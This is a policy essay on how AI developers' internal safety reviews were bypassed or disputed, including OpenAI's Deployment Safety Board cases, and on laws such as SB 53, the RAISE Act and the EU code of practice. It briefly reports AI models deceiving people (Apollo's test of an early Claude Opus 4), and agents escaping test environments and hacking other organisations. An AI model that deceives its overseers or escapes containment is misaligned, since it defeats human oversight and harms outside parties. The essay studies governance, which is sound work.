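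These steps need not delay an emergency stop, because the company can let staff stop a model first and argue afterwards. Urgent releases are harder to handle. A developer might need to replace a model that attackers have learned to exploit, or give a capable model to the people defending a hospital's computers during an attack. Ten days of review could then do more harm than a hasty release.

OpenAI's framework has a fast track for rapidly developing risks. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews a report urgently, and its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership. A company that blocks launches by default would need a similar process for urgent releases. The chief executive could go ahead after getting consent by telephone from one director outside management, then file written reasons within 24 hours.

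British ministers used directions in this way in 2020, when the government had to start several Covid support schemes before officials could show that the schemes were good value. The signed directions let the spending begin and recorded the officials' doubts. But a product team worried about a rival's launch will also feel that its release is urgent, so emergency approvals could become routine. To prevent this, a developer could make each approval expire after seven days unless the board's safety committee renewed it, and withdraw the model if the committee refused.

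## Cases in which internal review was bypassed or disputed

AI companies rarely publish their internal arguments over safety reviews. The best-documented ones took place at OpenAI in 2022 and 2023, and most concerned the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor.

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft began reviewing models together through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose job was to examine powerful new models for serious risks before either company released them. Because Microsoft could build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as the search engine Bing, only a joint committee could cover every release, and only if both companies told it their plans. Neither company seems to have published the DSB's full rules, including who decided whether a particular model needed review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which now settles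 such doubtful cases, did not yet exist.

### The test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested a chatbot with some Bing users in India without waiting for the Deployment Safety Board's review. The chatbot ran partly on an early version of GPT-4, months before OpenAI released that model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI, disclosed the test to The New York Times in June 2024. He said colleagues had told him that Microsoft lacked the DSB's approval, and that when the DSB found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from offering the chatbot more widely. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it said instead that Bing had run small trials with an early version of the model that became GPT-4. It conceded that the DSB had not reviewed the trials beforehand, but said that approval came later. This concession is the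 best evidence that the breach happened, since Microsoft had strong reason to maintain its denial.

OpenAI's directors apparently heard about the breach by accident. TBPN Digest (2025), an unsigned summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, says that one director learned of it in a hallway conversation after a six-hour board meeting. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had not mentioned it there.

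Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in 2026 that the model in the India test posed no great danger. She thought the breach still mattered as a precedent, because a company needs its staff to follow safety procedures reliably before its models become dangerous. If a product manager skips a review without consequence, other managers in a hurry can cite that as an example.

In *OpenAI #12*, published in his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the test may have done harm because text about the chatbot, known as Sydney, later entered the training data of other models and could affect them permanently. That is possible, but most of that text probably came from Bing's much larger public launch in February 2023, not from the small trial in India.

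The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) seems to have had authority over Microsoft's public test of an unreleased model, since Microsoft needed its approval afterwards. But the board had no way to penalize Microsoft for starting early. As far as is publicly known, Microsoft lost nothing by doing so, and the late approval let it continue. The DSB also couldn't object to a test it hadn't heard about. A technical lock might have worked better than a penalty. If Microsoft's servers had required a key from the DSB to run an unreleased model for the public, Microsoft would have had to ask the board before starting the test.

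### The December 2022 approvals

At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, asked for the documentation and found that the DSB had approved only one.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* and Mowshowitz both repeat this story, but both summarise the same article by Hagey, so neither independently confirms it. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* says Hagey's account is based on dozens of interviews with insiders. The approval records are not public.

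Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions". According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board 'Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch'*, she said the directors could therefore hardly know how well those processes were working. Another former director, Tasha McCauley, said in recorded court testimony that she had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported.

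OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner that the company was disappointed she kept returning to these issues. He and fellow director Larry Summers also wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. That may well be true, but both men joined the board after the events of 2022 and have no firsthand knowledge of what Altman told the earlier directors.

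A chief executive with several related features in progress could honestly mix up which ones had passed review. Toner complained, according to Fortune (2024), that Altman could always produce an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each problem. A director can infer very little from one mistake about approvals, but confusion is a less plausible explanation for several mistakes that all make the company look more careful than it was. Outsiders have seen too few of the underlying records to count any such mistakes.

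Toner said the directors also learned about ChatGPT from Twitter, after OpenAI had launched it in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, then a board member, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Taylor and Summers answered that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, which had already been available for more than eight months. That is a decent reason not to expect a new danger from the model, but the directors could have weighed it themselves if someone had told them about the launch beforehand.

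In both cases the board had the formal authority it needed but lacked information. Toner got the facts about the three enhancements because she asked for records instead of accepting a summary, but nobody could have asked for records of the India test without first suspecting that it existed. A standing list of every planned test and release, with the DSB's decision beside each, would have given the board the missing information in both cases.

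### The disputed exemption for GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). She checked with the company's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's. She then sent the model for review.

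Jurors in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI saw Murati's video deposition on 6 May 2026. In it, a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, and she answered "no", according to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. The court also heard that by the autumn of 2023 she found Altman "not always" candid with her.

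In autumn 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, wrote a 52-page memo about Altman for three of his fellow directors. One part accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the DSB. In his own deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that the screenshots in that part all came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about it. He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The memo therefore repeats Murati's account without confirming it. Hagey's reporting gives that account some separate support, since the head lawyer, according to Mowshowitz's summary, denied ever giving the advice.

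Musk's lawyers went further than Murati, telling an expert witness, the former Columbia Law School dean David Schizer, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer replied that a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His answer assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove those facts, and Murati's testimony contradicts the claim that there was no review. His opinion still applies if Altman made a false statement about what OpenAI's lawyers had said.

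OpenAI's broader answer to the lawsuit was that Musk wanted to damage a competitor to his own company, xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. That is a fair reason to be wary of how Musk's lawyers used the episode, but it does little to explain Murati's testimony. She runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, but in 2023 she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive. It is also possible that Altman misunderstood a conversation with a lawyer.

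Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of Altman, thinks it would not have been crazy to exempt GPT-4 Turbo from DSB review. The model was a new version of one the public already used. But the DSB's jurisdiction was not settled. Someone else could prevent a review by declaring a model outside the DSB's remit, and a spoken report of a lawyer's view was nearly enough to do that. The review went ahead because Murati was senior enough to question the chief executive's word and called Kwon. A more junior engineer might not have questioned it or made the call. Murati's call would have been unnecessary if exemptions had counted only when signed, with a copy sent to the reviewers.

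### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 but could not make the decision last, and he was back within five days.

Sutskever testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in quick succession during 2023, which changed the board's balance. Sutskever then collected his evidence at the request of the independent directors, most likely Adam D'Angelo. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. Toner has given the same reason for acting without warning.

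Secrecy helped the directors reach the vote to dismiss Altman, but it hurt them afterwards. They told the public only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey, they felt unable to say more because much of their information came from Murati, whom they wanted to protect. They made her interim chief executive without telling even her why they had dismissed Altman, and she pressed them for a fuller explanation. Murati testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

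Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which they could easily have done because Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Sutskever had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. On the Saturday, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled that the talks were extremely brief and ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

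Toner said that a company lawyer tried to pressure her with what she called an intimidation tactic (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). After Altman returned, Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell testified that she worried about their successors, who lacked the same kind of safety experience.

Toner said in December 2023 that Altman's dismissal was about trust, not AI safety, so it should not be treated as a failed safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the affair for OpenAI. Taylor cites its finding that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

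The dismissal is still relevant to oversight offices, because inaccurate information about safety processes was one of the directors' reasons for distrusting Altman. The directors had knowledge, jurisdiction and the most severe sanction available to a board, but they could not make their decision last because they lacked a replacement whom the staff would follow, reasons they could state in public, and enough money and support to withstand the immediate backlash.

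Some of that was within the directors' control. Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had suggested other people for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. Interviews with Kwon and a few others might have given the directors evidence they could cite without exposing Murati.

### The verdict in Musk v. Altman

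Musk sought $150 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. The jury rejected his lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

The verdict does not settle who was right about the DSB, because the jury could reject Musk's claims whether or not it believed Murati. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose by becoming a business. Before the jurors came in, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial pitting Musk* (2026).

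Many of the witnesses had something at stake. Schizer charged Musk's side $1,500 an hour. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Sutskever's criticism of Altman is more credible because it went against his own interests. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Miller (2026) reports that several other witnesses, including OpenAI's "chief futurist", disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments. The futurist testified that Musk had called him a jackass for questioning Musk's commitment to safety.

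Under cross-examination, Campbell conceded that she thought OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's. Musk had said that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, and he agreed that xAI has that risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Both answers are a reason not to assume that OpenAI was unusually careless, though they don't excuse a skipped review there.

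### Cases at other developers

xAI has admitted to a bypass more plainly than OpenAI ever did. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation and had circumvented the company's review of such changes. It promised that employees would no longer be able to alter the instructions without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

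The reviewers had authority over the change, but the system let an employee make it without them. Two months later, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and xAI blamed a separate update to its code that had been live for 16 hours. In January 2026, Grok generated large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent, some reportedly of minors. The European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations, according to *'Grok hasn't driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has'* (The Indian Express, 2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone inside xAI reviewed the image feature or objected to it.

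The New York Times reported in April 2023 that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch of the chatbot Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper, Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for such reviews, removed their recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added to the list of risks. She also said that the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch Bard because it was an experiment.

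If Gennai was right about the rules, the reviewers had no authority over the decision they cared about most. Even so, the senior leaders who approved the launch could have read the original recommendation alongside her version with little downside. Someone who edits a recommendation before it reaches decision-makers can distort what they learn about the review, as can a chief executive who summarises approvals from memory.

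In Meta's best-known case, the company's chief ethicist and staff from its legal, public policy and engineering teams approved an internal rulebook that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Review was not bypassed, so giving the reviewers more power would not have helped. Reuters published details of the rulebook in August 2025. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

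Anthropic itself reported most of its documented lapses, including a late round of evaluations, disclosed in 2024, and contractor platforms where its filters did not run for eleven months. Those reports do not describe an executive overruling a reviewer.

A change to the rules can also make a bypass unnecessary. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the model would have to meet by excluding some attacks by sophisticated insiders. It recorded the change in its policy's revision history. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but once it took effect, a reviewer who thought the earlier one was right had no breach to report.

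### How the cases became public

Nearly everything known about the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) comes from people who left OpenAI or from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who runs a rival company. Musk's lawyers could demand internal messages and question former executives under oath. Nobody has done the same to Google DeepMind or Anthropic over a model launch, so any similar disputes there remain private. Anthropic also looks worse than it would if it published less.

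The number of DSB reviews that went smoothly is also unknown; neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published it. Three disputes in 60 reviews would be a fairly good record, but three in six would mean that half the reviews were disputed.

When a review works, the public usually doesn't hear about it. If a safety team asks for two more weeks and the product team agrees, customers never learn that there was an earlier release date. One exception is Apollo Research's 2025 test of an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally, because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic published the advice with the finished model, which it said had the problem to a lesser degree.

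OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Helen Toner, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman three years earlier, called the delay "a good decision on their part" in an interview on WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She added that, with a competitor close behind, it is an open question whether the public can trust any of these companies to weigh the risks as the public would want. OpenAI has not published how often its safety staff ask for a delay and do not get one.

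## Laws that support internal offices from outside

The employees who objected to Google's Bard in 2023 could complain only to more senior people inside the company, and any manager who overruled them probably broke no law. Since 2025, new rules in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have given safety staff rules they can cite when they object.

A law can strengthen an internal safety office without giving it any powers, as long as refusing the office's requests exposes the company or its executives to a penalty, a public report or an investigator who can demand documents. Without such a law, a head of safety who wants another week of tests is asking a favour. If the company's published framework requires the tests and the attorney general can sue the company for skipping them, the company's lawyers will probably support the request.

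A fine adds a term to the earlier condition for overruling the safety office, in which $G$ was the gain from launching on time and $pL$ the company's own expected loss. If $F$ is the fine for overruling the office unlawfully and $q$ the chance of having to pay it, the chief executive will launch when

$$G > pL + qF$$

Suppose $G$ is again $50 million and $pL$ is $40 million. A fine of $1 million, even if certain, raises the right-hand side only to $41 million, so the company launches. A 5 per cent chance of a $600 million fine raises it to $70 million, so the company waits. Fines under the US state laws are on the order of $1 million. European fines can reach 3 per cent of sales, which is $600 million for a company with $20 billion in sales.

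| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Who enforces it | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | State attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most duties start in 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then up to $3 million |
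| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Commission can enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| OpenAI's undertakings | In effect since October 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | No set fine |
| Delaware oversight duties | Case law since 1996; extended to officers in 2023 | Shareholders, suing for the company | Damages, paid to the company |

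### California's SB 53

The main duties in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or uses one extensively in-house.

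SB 53 does not require a safety office, let alone one with a veto or a budget. A framework in which the chief executive decides everything could comply. But if a developer has written in its framework that a safety group reviews every launch, skipping the review breaks the law as well as company policy.

SB 53 mostly enforces promises that the company chose to make. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has expressly promised its reviewers access to training logs, so a head of research wouldn't break SB 53 by withholding them. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it could launch a model before publishing them.

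The ban on false statements may help an office more than the fines do. It covers materially false or misleading statements by a large developer about catastrophic risk, or about whether it has followed its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. If the head of safety refuses in writing to confirm a sentence in a launch report, executives who publish it anyway will find it harder to claim good faith.

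Developers also have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries cover danger before release, which company launch reviews can miss. The duty to report incidents is narrow, because most categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. No such harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI's agents injured no one when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack.

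SB 53's whistleblower rules protect employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These employees may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The definition covers most staff of an oversight office but probably leaves out a product engineer who notices that a filter is off. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower statute if they report a violation of law, but a dangerous launch may not violate any law.

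The protection is fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to, for example, a dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can also issue an order against the company before trial and keep it in force during an appeal, whereas ordinary employment contracts rarely offer a safety officer more than money. The judge must consider whether the case would frighten other staff into silence.

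Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for these employees. They must give the person who reports monthly updates on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, excluding anyone the report accuses. Anthropic had already promised its board quarterly updates on complaints, and the law now requires some of them.

An early dispute showed how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. Companies write these frameworks themselves, and although they shouldn't be fined for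 an honest reading of an unclear sentence, SB 53 gives them little reason to write clearer ones.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the original *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same thresholds and almost the same list of what a framework must cover. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each item on the list, while the amended *RAISE Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. This difference could matter because New York's version gives a safety team better grounds for insisting that the company write down who decides what.

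Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours can start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so executives can't delay the report by putting off a formal finding. However, MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act leaves out the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. New York's general labour law protects some of the whistleblower reports that those drafts covered.

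New York has also created a permanent office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), to read what the companies send. DIGIT is part of the state's financial regulator, and the large developers fund it. It can write further reporting rules, which could clarify some of what the statute leaves vague. A new centre at Binghamton University will help it review company frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This could help a safety team, because an informed outsider may ask executives the same questions the team has been asking.

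By late November New York had opened its registration portal, and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit (on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*). Nobody can yet know how strictly the state or its attorney general will enforce the law.

The federal government may try to block these state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the agencies would need to win in court or Congress would have to act. SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law overrides it.

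### Europe's Commitment 8

The EU code of practice covers a company's internal organisation in more detail than the state laws do. The code is voluntary, but developers of the most capable models can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

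Under Commitment 8 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories divide four responsibilities among their staff and directors:

- oversight of how the company handles systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from its most capable models;
- ownership of the risks, which falls to the people who run activities such as research and product development;
- support and monitoring, by people who help the risk owners and check on them;
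- assurance to the board, or a similar independent body, that the whole process is adequate.

This is close to the three lines model. Under the code, an arrangement is also presumed to be good enough if a board committee oversees risk, an executive who does not run research or products monitors it, and someone such as a head of internal audit provides the assurance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer might not have fitted the monitoring role when the chief science officer held the post, because that person also helped direct research.

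The company's management bodies must oversee whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's safety researchers once struggled to get chips, and under this clause they could have asked the board to consider the shortage. The clause sets no minimum share, though, so a board could consider a shortage and still leave the allocation unchanged. Signatories also commit to a "healthy risk culture", in which staff can challenge decisions about risk and have enough independence to assess it without bias.

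The code calls for measures "as appropriate", and the company can organise the responsibilities to suit its own structure. Commitment 8 does not give the monitoring executive the power to stop a launch.

The European Commission's powers give the commitment more weight. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. A head of research who refuses to show logs to an internal auditor may later have to show them to the Commission, so the company's lawyers may prefer the auditor to see them first.

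The Commission may soon test these powers. It plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 or January 2027, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The case concerns agents that got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers to its questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

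The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute among lawyers over whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat them as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If that argument fails, European law will help a safety team much less with dangers that arise before release.

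### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI also has obligations that no other developer has. It needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. Delaware's Kathy Jennings recorded the terms in a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

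Under Delaware's terms, the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. These terms are firmer than most of OpenAI's public descriptions of the committee. An executive therefore can't settle a dispute just by showing that a model scored below the thresholds.

The committee must remain part of the nonprofit. Its chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend the board's meetings, and must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus any additional information they are given on safety and security. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the chair, who did not serve on the company's board. Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 appears to have met that condition about a month before the deadline.

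Because these are commitments to public officials, OpenAI's leaders can't quietly drop them as they could a company policy. An attorney general who thought OpenAI had broken them could go to court, but would first have to find out. The officials get advance notice of significant governance changes, but not of a launch that the committee questioned. The terms also give little protection to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members still depend on OpenAI's executives for their appointments.

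### What directors must know

Delaware case law also puts pressure on the directors of OpenAI and Anthropic. The relevant line of cases began with *Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that had paid roughly $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for reporting to them on whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors breach this duty if they utterly fail to create such a system, or create one and then consciously ignore it.

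Plaintiffs rarely win, because they must show more than honest incompetence. But since 2019 the courts have let more cases proceed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), shareholders sued the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Managers had received test results showing listeria in the factories, but the board had no committee for food safety and no regular procedure for hearing about it, although it was the company's most important legal risk. The court allowed the suit to proceed. Two years later another court let shareholders pursue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the case settled for $237.5 million.

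An AI developer's directors are in a similar position to Blue Bell's if they hear about dangerous test results only when the chief executive chooses to mention them. A safety officer who asks for a regular slot at board meetings can point out that it protects the directors as well as the public.

In January 2023, a Delaware judge ruled that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, usually limited to their own area of responsibility. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's, and the defendant was the company's former head of human resources. The suit later failed, but under the rule, a head of safety at an AI developer who sees signs of serious lawbreaking must pass them upwards. A head of research who ignores such signs in the research division may also risk liability. Officers worried about being sued could report so much that directors have trouble finding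 the important warnings.

These duties protect the company from its own managers but do not directly protect the public. In 2022 a court dismissed a shareholder suit against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The court found that the directors had handled cybersecurity poorly, but that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. On that reasoning, directors who approve a reckless but legal launch face little risk of liability.

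SB 53 may give internal safety offices more leverage, because a developer that departs from its own safety framework now breaks California law. Delaware law also bars directors from knowingly having a company break the law for profit. If the head of safety warns the board in a memo that a launch would violate the framework, the board can't approve the launch just because a $50 million gain exceeds a $1 million fine. No court seems to have applied these two rules together to an AI developer yet, but a cautious general counsel would take such a memo seriously.

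Shareholders still have to learn that the memo exists. They can ask a Delaware company for records, but since 2025 the law has mostly limited them to formal material such as minutes and board papers. A warning in the board papers is therefore much more useful to them than one in an email to the chief executive. Anthropic became more exposed to such requests in November 2026 because anyone could then buy its shares.

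### How the companies responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote separate documents for the new laws. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

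OpenAI designates the new document, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework can go beyond what the law requires. This is understandable, since a company that could be fined for missing any of its goals would publish fewer of them. But the promise to halt development of a model at the Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI broke that promise, it could argue that it had still complied with its official framework. The state could reply that the new document refers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments, and that false statements about managing catastrophic risk are illegal wherever a company makes them.

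For Europe, OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its most capable models. The subsidiary's directors "exercise systemic risk oversight" for EU purposes and oversee material changes to the framework.

On paper, this creates another group of people who can ask questions. They have a strong reason to do so, because their company answers to the Commission and they have their own duties under Irish law. In principle, they could refuse to offer a model in Europe. But the framework gives them no staff, no stated right to test results and no express power to delay a launch. It doesn't name them or require any of them to be independent of management. A parent company can normally replace a subsidiary's directors, so it might soon replace a board that opposed it. OpenAI may have given them more authority in documents it hasn't published.

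The framework gives the company's legal department a larger role. The Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and several others can propose changes, but the lawyers oversee the process and decide which updates are necessary. Lawyers are good at spotting rule violations but less likely to notice that a safety test measures the wrong thing.

### Paperwork and power

In a May 2024 article in The Economist, former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley called for governments to regulate AI companies. After their time on the board, they no longer believed that self-governance could reliably withstand the pressure for profit. They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it should have been OpenAI, which had a nonprofit board and a written mission.

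Toner and McCauley had just lost a fight with OpenAI's chief executive, and the company's new directors disputed their account, which also covers only one case. But the board they describe had unusually strong formal powers, and a typical safety team has much weaker ones. Toner and McCauley supported regulation, though they warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies and protect the leading ones from competition.

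A more sceptical argument is that laws such as SB 53 still leave companies to govern themselves, while requiring them to produce more documents. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued that US law rewarded companies for having compliance programmes although little evidence showed that the programmes reduced misconduct, and that companies could adopt them just for appearance. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written to illustrate good practice, has headings for responsibilities, resources and risk culture. An AI developer could adapt the text in a week without changing who prevails in a dispute about a launch.

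The best evidence on this question comes from another field, workplace diversity. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied what 708 American workplaces did between 1971 and 2002 to bring more women and Black people into management. Diversity training and formal evaluations of managers had the least effect. Making particular staff or committees responsible for results was followed by the broadest gains, and it made the other measures work better. Some programmes also had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, and these employers typically put a manager in charge of compliance.

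Hiring managers is very different from testing AI models, and employers who appointed such staff may already have been keener on change. Still, the result suggests that Krawiec's criticism applies more to some duties than to others. A law that makes a named person responsible, as Commitment 8 does, will probably achieve more than one that requires another description of a process.

### Outside verifiers

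If companies can satisfy a law with documents, an independent auditor could check whether the documents are true. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to report on their compliance and assess their internal controls, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) adds that the auditor must examine governance processes and identify material deviations from the law. The developer must publish a redacted version of the report.

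An auditor with that remit could ask how often executives overruled the safety team and whether the team received the records it requested. The safety team could tell the auditor things that its own managers hadn't passed on. Managers might also cooperate more with the team in the months before an audit.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois bill. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that it would require private firms to make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). TechNet has a point, because there is no settled standard for an adequate safety test. Its objection is weaker for governance, where an auditor can check whether a company held a required review before a launch.

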